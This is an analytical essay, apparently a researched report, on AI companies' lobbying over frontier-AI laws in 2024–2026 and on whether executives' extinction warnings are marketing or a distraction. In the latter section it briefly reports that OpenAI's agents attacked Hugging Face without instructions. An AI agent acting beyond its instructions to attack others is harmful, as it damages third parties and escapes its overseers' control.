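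Anthropic's requests don't fit the barrier-to-entry reading well, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for lighter duties. The bill's cost threshold already protected nearly all start-ups, and Anthropic didn't ask Wiener to lower it. But one request might have helped it against competitors. Anthropic wanted a company's liability for a catastrophe to depend partly on the quality of its safety plan, and it presumably thought its own plan was among the best. People who wanted a strong law complain instead that Anthropic helped weaken the bill and then gave it only lukewarm support.

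OpenAI argued for leaving the matter to Congress, but fifteen months after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Congress had not created one. In practice, OpenAI was asking for no rule for the time being, which made its argument less convincing.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener returned in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier draft required outside audits, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.0015% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate.

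Anthropic endorsed the bill days before the legislature passed it, and said that it would make official what Anthropic and other leading companies already did. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic asks for rules that suit itself is most accurate here, since the law put almost no new burden on the company. But it's hard to call the law a barrier to entry, because it didn't apply to most start-ups and put little burden on OpenAI and Google, which had already published similar safety documents.

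In August 2025, OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California should treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or agreed to let a federal centre test its models, both of which were voluntary. That month, OpenAI also used its court case against Musk to subpoena Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had worked on SB 53. The subpoena demanded, among other things, his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. A defendant could fairly ask that, but it is hard to see why the answer required messages about a state safety law.

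New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In its original form, the Act would have barred large developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that such fines could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-wrote the bill, replied that the bill didn't apply to them, because it covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on training.

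Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The new version dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept a stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a state office to oversee the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

Clark's objection is some evidence that his company didn't want to burden small rivals, but companies of every size often cite small businesses when they object to a bill.

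### Overriding the states

Many AI companies want Congress to override state AI laws with a single national law, an approach called federal preemption. Their argument is reasonable, because a company can't easily train one model for California and another for New York. But if Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with a weak rule, or with nothing, it would remove the only binding rules that exist.

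In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting any federal safety rules in their place. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. OpenAI had already asked the White House to shield companies from state laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, calling it "far too blunt". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

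The companies that lobbied for this ban were resisting regulation, as companies ordinarily do, not trying to keep anyone out of the market. Start-ups would have escaped the state laws too, and a16z, which invests in start-ups, wanted the ban as much as anyone.

Later proposals would have overridden state laws in exchange for federal duties on AI companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. The draft came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that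 a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, senators were negotiating a tougher version of the trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would have legally required companies to take reasonable precautions, known as a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models. It would still have overridden state laws.

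Neither draft is a good example of a barrier to entry. Audits of four leading companies would cost a newcomer nothing and would probably help it catch up. The override would have benefited the leaders by sparing them stricter laws that states might pass later.

### The political money

The companies and their owners have also spent heavily to influence who gets elected to write the laws. Most of this money goes through super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates.

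The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are among its other main donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Meta set up its own groups, which focus on state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that it planned to spend $65 million on them. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a rival network that wants stronger safeguards.

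Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, and in November he and Altman published their essay asking for shared limits on AI's abilities, a few months after Brockman helped pay for a campaign against strict regulation. The essay gave the government no role in setting those limits, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile.

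The biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Some of its advertisements attacked him over his old job at the data company Palantir and didn't mention AI regulation. Bores lost, although Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't get an opponent of regulation in Bores's place.

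*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the November election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races. But more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, so it is easy to read too much into the results. A longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), puts the cryptocurrency industry's total spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

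Leading the Future's most expensive loss in a competitive general election was in South Carolina. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, by Stan's count, and her opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". Public First also lost in Alabama, where it spent $960,000 helping a Republican through a primary before he was defeated in November. It did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a congressman who lost his seat.

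Most Republicans backed by either side lost, which suggests party mattered more than AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped them. But a voter who objects to a nearby data centre doesn't necessarily want the government to test frontier models.

The donors may still benefit from their spending despite losing the close races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. White describes the same practice among cryptocurrency groups, which give modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, to reward their loyalty. Such spending can help the donors years later, when a bill reaches a committee.

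Anthropic deserves the same suspicion as the others. It donated to a group that helps elect the people who will regulate Anthropic, which is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation. But its money supported candidates who wanted more regulation, while the Brockmans' and Andreessen's supported those who wanted less.

### The bills of December 2026

A month after the election, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and the newsletter calls that "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

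| Bill | Who would test the models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Sets federal safety standards, allows limits on how fast abilities grow, and makes developers liable for unintended acts by their models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Has no binding federal safety standards |

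Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act replaces H.R. 9925, the version she and Obernolte introduced in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought the earlier version could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

The SAFE AI Act closely resembles the principles that Amodei published the same week. It would put evaluators inside the companies and let officials slow the growth of capabilities. Officials could also require meaningful human oversight, which would allow them to ban fully automated AI research. A critic could reasonably take this as evidence of Anthropic's influence. But the evaluators would work for the government, unlike METR's team at Anthropic, and the pacing rules would be legally binding rather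 than voluntary. The liability provision could also be very expensive for a company that sells AI agents to millions of customers.

The bill's main weakness is delay. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, or in the middle of 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

These texts are so new that companies' praise for them in principle is weak evidence. The amendments each company's lobbyists request will be much better evidence, particularly those on liability and on who employs the evaluators. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

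### What researchers have found

Academic studies of AI companies' political influence have mostly found, or worried about, weak regulation rather than regulation that keeps out newcomers.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Only the last leaves much room for the barrier-to-entry argument. Asked how companies get their influence, 15 experts mentioned setting the agenda, which means deciding what policymakers talk about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over universities, and nine control of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the industry's status, which can make officials want to please it. These are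 informed opinions from a small group, so we can't tell from them how often any of this changes a law.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger project by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, appeared in June 2026. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and breaking existing laws. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

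That number depends heavily on how they chose the articles. They drew 25 at random from a set that researchers had shared in a private forum, which was deliberately made up of articles about regulation and capture. For the other 75, they searched Google News for AI policy stories around three international AI summits and the final talks on the EU's Act. They kept only Reuters stories with words such as "openai", "antitrust" or "regulat" in the title, narrowed these to 181 by hand, and sampled from those. Lobbying turned up in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones.

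Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed their differences until they agreed on a final list. The method is legitimate, but their initial disagreement suggests that capture is hard to recognise even for people who have spent months defining it.

The researchers found at least one mechanism in 89 of the 100 articles, but that doesn't mean companies had captured 89% of AI policy. The paper "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and its definition of capture is much broader than Stigler's. A company that ignores copyright law may be doing something wrong, but it hasn't taken over the regulator. The background section also contains occasional careless errors, such as describing Leading the Future as a creation of Andreessen's firm, Brockman and Zuckerberg, when Meta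 has its own groups.

In 49 articles, Birhane and colleagues found companies and officials using arguments that served to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Others were that a country would fall behind, or that lawmakers don't understand the technology. Nearly all are reasons to have fewer rules or to delay them. The articles end in March 2025, before SB 53 and the proposals of 2026, so the study can't show whether the companies' arguments have changed since.

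Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can also use safety techniques to avoid regulation, a subtler form of resistance. For example, a company may say that a privacy law doesn't cover its data because it has replaced them with artificial data. It may also cite its own tests and training methods as a reason for regulators to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. OpenAI's suggestion that California accept a voluntary testing agreement in place of its own law is a good example of what they describe. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits their argument less well, because Anthropic asked California to turn voluntary practices into legal duties. The paper doesn't try to measure how often companies use safety work to avoid regulation.

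American agencies often invite written comments from the public before they act, and anyone can read those comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 government requests and proposals about AI. They wanted to test the fear of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match.

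Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. A small group of organisations made over half of all self-citations.

This is good evidence that companies don't win by citing more studies, but they may not need to. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research on other subjects in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had an outsized influence on final rules. They also left out reports attached to comments, where a company with a large research staff might well put its evidence. A company that can meet with the president's advisers also has less reason to put its best arguments in a public comment.

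### Do compute thresholds protect the leaders?

Several of these laws apply only above a certain amount of computing. Whether that spares small companies depends on what a training run costs. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, while a run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million. Hardly any newcomer would cross the higher threshold by accident, but a well-funded start-up could easily cross the lower one, and the fixed costs of compliance might then exceed its training costs.

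Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill would not have applied to any model the company had released. Training a model of the type Meta builds takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word or word-piece in the training text. Meta's largest public model had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion word-pieces, so training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the bill's threshold. Meta presumably opposed the bill with its next models in mind.

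New information from Anthropic has complicated the argument. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and adds that the figures include the later stages of training. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the 10^26 threshold.

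So the threshold in SB 53 missed most of the new models from Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies. Anthropic probably still has to publish a safety framework, because a single model above the threshold brings a developer under the law. But the law requires a report with each new model only if that model is above the threshold. Anthropic publishes these reports anyway, though under this law it could stop for most of its models.

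If the threshold favoured anyone, then, it favoured companies that train efficiently, whatever their size. As methods improve, a fixed threshold becomes a weaker barrier to newcomers and a weaker safeguard. If everyone's efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a start-up could match today's leaders while staying well below the threshold.

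Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had since June proposed 10^25 for large developers. He thought this might affect Anthropic more than most companies, because it believes its training is more efficient than its competitors'. The change would give Anthropic new duties for most of its models, but would add none for a rival whose models all take more than 10^26 operations to train.

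This is some of the better evidence against the barrier-to-entry reading, but it has limits. Outsiders can't check the claim about efficiency, since most companies keep their figures secret. If a legislature copied the lower number but left out the restriction to large developers, the rule would apply to start-ups and to groups that give their models away. Anthropic must also have known for much of the year that the law didn't cover its models, but it told the public only in December. McCandlish says publishing the figures puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, which is probably true.

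OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure for voluntary limits, called pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that the measure ignores the later stage, in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve problems. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to Radar Digital, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Under a limit on loss alone, a company could keep improving its models through later training, and the companies with the most money to spend on it would gain the most. Kaplan prefers combining tests of finished models' abilities with checks by outside evaluators who have access to a company's internal work.

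### Barriers or resistance

Meta's record fits plain resistance to regulation. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign Europe's code and funded its own political groups. Its lobbyists also supported a ten-year ban on state laws, with nothing to replace them. Google has acted similarly but more quietly, although it did sign the code. Hassabis's proposal for a standards body may be sincere, but Google has not so far lobbied in that direction. The record of Andreessen's firm also fits resistance to regulation, which the firm has never hidden.

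OpenAI's words and conduct differ more than any other company's. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, which alarmed people who feared a barrier to entry, but OpenAI then opposed the strongest state bill and preferred voluntary agreements over California's law. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to shut out competitors, it could have lobbied for something similar on several occasions. Its critics on the left were therefore mostly right about what it was doing, while those on the right were mostly wrong.

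Musk is harder to classify. He supported SB 1047 even though it was likely to cover his own company, but one such act doesn't establish a pattern.

Anthropic is the only one of these companies whose conduct could fit the barrier-to-entry reading, because only it has repeatedly supported binding laws, but the fit is poor. The laws it supported exempted small companies or required little of them, the changes it sought to SB 1047 made the bill less demanding, and the threshold it now proposes would cover more of its own models. The milder charge, that Anthropic has mainly supported laws requiring what it already does, is more convincing. The SAFE AI Act would require much more, so Anthropic's lobbying on liability and government evaluators should be a much harder test of its sincerity than anything in SB 53.

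## Are the warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch or a distraction?

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, as did Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of researchers. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a nonprofit, kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice such fears. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

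The argument intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he claimed that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post had 24 million views within two days. Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same week.

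### Two accusations

Executives rarely warn that their product might kill everyone, and many critics think AI executives do so because it sells. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replied to Coxon that a warning can be true and still be an advertisement. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need to sell something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the human race. He writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

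The other accusation is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation, copying artists' work and treating some groups unfairly. This would suit the companies, because courts can fine them for present harms but not for a possible future extinction. The science writer Philip Ball makes this charge in the title of his article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). In another essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it.

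Some critics make both accusations. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He also argues that the fantasy hides real damage. But the two accusations need separate evidence. Calling the warnings a sales pitch implies that they bring in customers or investors, while calling them a distraction implies that they make people who hear them care less about present harms, or lead governments to do less about those harms.

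In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander called the sales-pitch and distraction stories, along with the charge of regulatory capture, "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to the AI companies worry just as much, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plot would be "incredibly dumb" as a business plan. Alexander isn't neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI may destroy humanity, but his arguments can be checked.

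### What other researchers think

Alexander's main evidence that outsiders worry too is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

The question combines extinction with a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so an answer of 10% doesn't mean a 10% chance that everyone dies. The organisers also ask several versions of the question, including one with a limit of a hundred years and one specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI. In the 2023 round, the median answer was 5% for most versions and 10% for one, and the share of researchers who answered 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%. Alexander's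 "over half" is at the top of that range, so it may come from the version that produces the highest answers, or researchers may have grown more worried in a year.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection to the survey, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Critics also say that people who already fear AI may be more likely to reply. In the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part.

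AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has a good answer in its *FAQ* to the complaint that worried people were more likely to reply. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and people were paid to take part. The survey also asked them how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about this little or hardly at all gave the same median chance of catastrophe as everyone else, 5%, so worried enthusiasts didn't produce the result. This doesn't make 5% a good forecast, and AI Impacts doesn't claim it does. It says the answers disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

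A larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict this one. In June and July 2024, 4,260 researchers answered an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than estimating a probability. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4% were about keeping AI under control or in line with human values. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were all more common answers. 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

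The two teams disagree about whose survey is better, and even about the response rate of the larger one. O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%, while AI Impacts says 4%. Both figures are based on the same 99,516 invitations. About 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the final data. All three rates are well below the 15% response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

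The results are compatible, though, because the questions are different. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Together the surveys suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously but few think of it first. This shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but not that outsiders are "just as concerned" as Amodei, who has asked the industry to slow down because of it.

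In the larger survey, researchers who worked in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This helps Alexander's case, because the complaint would be surprising from companies' own researchers if the companies were spreading fear to sell AI. However, few of these researchers worked for frontier companies, and models were much weaker in 2024, so opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

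### People who left

Alexander also points to people who gave up good jobs to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is wrong about Hinton, who had spent ten years at Google. But Hinton said he had left so that he could speak freely, and it is hard to see how he would profit from the warning. LeCun isn't worried, but he runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so anyone who dismisses warnings because of a speaker's financial interest should be equally careful with reassurances like his.

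Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI soon withdrew its threat to take back former employees' shares, but he couldn't have counted on that. Coxon left Anthropic two months before it sold shares to the public, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. The amount is uncertain because Coxon had worked mainly at OpenAI and had only recently joined Anthropic.

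Leaving can also bring rewards, such as fame and a following. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his position depends on people taking the danger seriously. Still, someone who wanted to profit from hype would have done better to keep the shares. The resignations are strong evidence that these people meant what they said.

Insiders' warnings are stronger evidence of what people in the industry believe than of whether those beliefs are true. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, rejects Coxon's prediction that humanity might be gone within five years, but defends him against people who had called him an entry-level employee or a political operative. Marcus thinks Coxon can testify to what his colleagues believe, but that some of his other claims are outside his expertise. Ball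 goes further and says working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. This may be true of their forecasts, but an insider is still the best witness to what other insiders say in private.

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers, if anything, choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and express more fear among themselves. That contradicts the sales-pitch theory, because someone using fear to sell a product would sound more alarmed in public than in private. Nobody else can check the conversations he describes, but people still at the companies supported his account of the fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years at 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes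 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

But the people who left don't vouch for their old employers. Coxon said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. If he is a reliable witness to his colleagues' fear, critics can fairly cite him on how the companies behave despite it.

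### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's history of Amodei's views is the most persuasive part of his case. On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. The transcript runs to 62 pages. At the time, OpenAI didn't exist, Anthropic was more than seven years away, and Amodei didn't work in technology.

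By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, where he and Christiano made up the safety team. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He said the people then working on AGI mostly agreed that safety mattered, but others would join once they saw how powerful AI was. "Can we make them cooperate as well?" he asked. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

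So Amodei was looking for a way to coordinate the industry nine years before he proposed one in public. He had no company to advertise and no shares to sell back then, so the 2026 share sale is unlikely to fully explain his proposal that year.

Altman's record goes back nearly as far but is more ambiguous. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he sent Musk the e-mail that led to OpenAI, so he may already have been thinking about starting something when he wrote the post. That June he told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that people would create great companies in the meantime. He was at least partly joking, but the joke shows that he could believe in the danger and see the business opportunity at the same time.

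The fact that someone has long held a belief doesn't explain why they express it more strongly at some times than at others. Amodei and Altman both moderated their predictions about lost jobs in the summer of 2026, as their companies prepared to sell shares. A vaccine maker that has sincerely worried about epidemics for twenty years might still, for commercial reasons, choose to publish its warning in the week before a share sale. The recent events that Amodei gave as his reasons in September, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are a reasonable explanation for the timing, but they don't rule out a commercial motive.

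### Would it be good business?

Whether the plot would be "incredibly dumb", as Alexander says, depends on the intended buyer. Warnings of catastrophe are least likely to attract ordinary customers. Someone choosing software to answer e-mails wants it to be accurate and cheap, and would see a risk of it escaping human control as a defect. Serazio's own research suggests that companies try to make AI seem friendly when they advertise to the public. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The companies showed AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters.

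Investors are a more likely audience for such a pitch, since they pay for what a company may become. But in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plays down the danger in its stock market filing, which it wrote for investors. If fear of extinction were the pitch, the filing would be the obvious place to make it. Companies can also attract investment without warning of catastrophe. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has built a fortune on AI while mocking Amodei's fears, and LeCun raised money for his company while saying he wasn't worried.

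The warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. Lawyers can quote them against a company if its model causes a disaster, and the warnings encourage legislators to write bills that could stop a company from training its next model. A company that only wanted to seem powerful could say its AI could cure cancer, which sounds just as impressive without frightening people.

But "incredibly dumb" is too strong, because the warnings haven't obviously hurt. Anthropic's shares sold above the expected price two months after Amodei asked for a slowdown. The warnings probably help most with recruitment. Researchers who fear AI would rather work for a company that shares their fear, and their scarcity makes each one very valuable. OpenAI's founders noticed in 2016 that their principles were useful for hiring. The warnings also make officials more likely to consult the people who give them, since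 someone who describes a danger in detail seems to understand it.

None of this requires a conspiracy, and Serazio never alleged one. Alexander fairly easily refutes the idea of a conspiracy, but he does much less to answer the claim that a sincere warning can make a company look important, and that its leaders may enjoy this benefit without having planned it.

Some critics add that the leaders exaggerate AI's power. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a group that campaigns against the AI industry, Jones (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism of one's own technology that promotes its power. He compares them with failed predictions such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years, and says there is no evidence that AI can improve itself. Recent evidence weakens his case. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face without instructions when he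 wrote, and METR concluded the same month that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's conclusion is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though it doesn't prove that a runaway process is under way.

The leaders' forecasts of AI's abilities have also held up better than Jones suggests. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Professional forecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders expected slightly too much, but a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has a reputation to defend. Leaders could also be right about what AI will be able to do in a year but wrong about whether it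 will kill anyone.

### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

Unlike most of this dispute, the distraction claim has been tested in experiments. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

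Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read about AI wiping out humanity, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits, each in five news headlines with short introductions. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. Everyone then rated AI's harms and benefits. If the distraction theory is right, people who read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the group that read nothing.

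| Experiment | What people rated about present harms | Effect of reading about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| May 2024 | How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024 | How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024 | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
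| June 2024 | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June 2024 | How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upward because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many will produce a few low p-values by luck.

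Only one row supports the distraction theory. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result deserves some weight, even though it just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the effect didn't appear in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every harm instead of one. The other six differences go the opposite way, though only the first is statistically convincing. The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, as intended, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but people in all the groups still thought present harms more likely than extinction.

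This is good evidence against the claim that readers of frightening headlines stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It fits the argument in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that people who become anxious about AI for one reason usually become more likely to believe other reasons for worry.

But people gave these ratings right after reading five headlines, and could give every harm a high score without giving anything up. Governments and newspapers have to choose which harms to focus on. If a committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, even if its members care about discrimination as much as ever. Research grants and front-page space are limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction, and notes that the experiments don't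 show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

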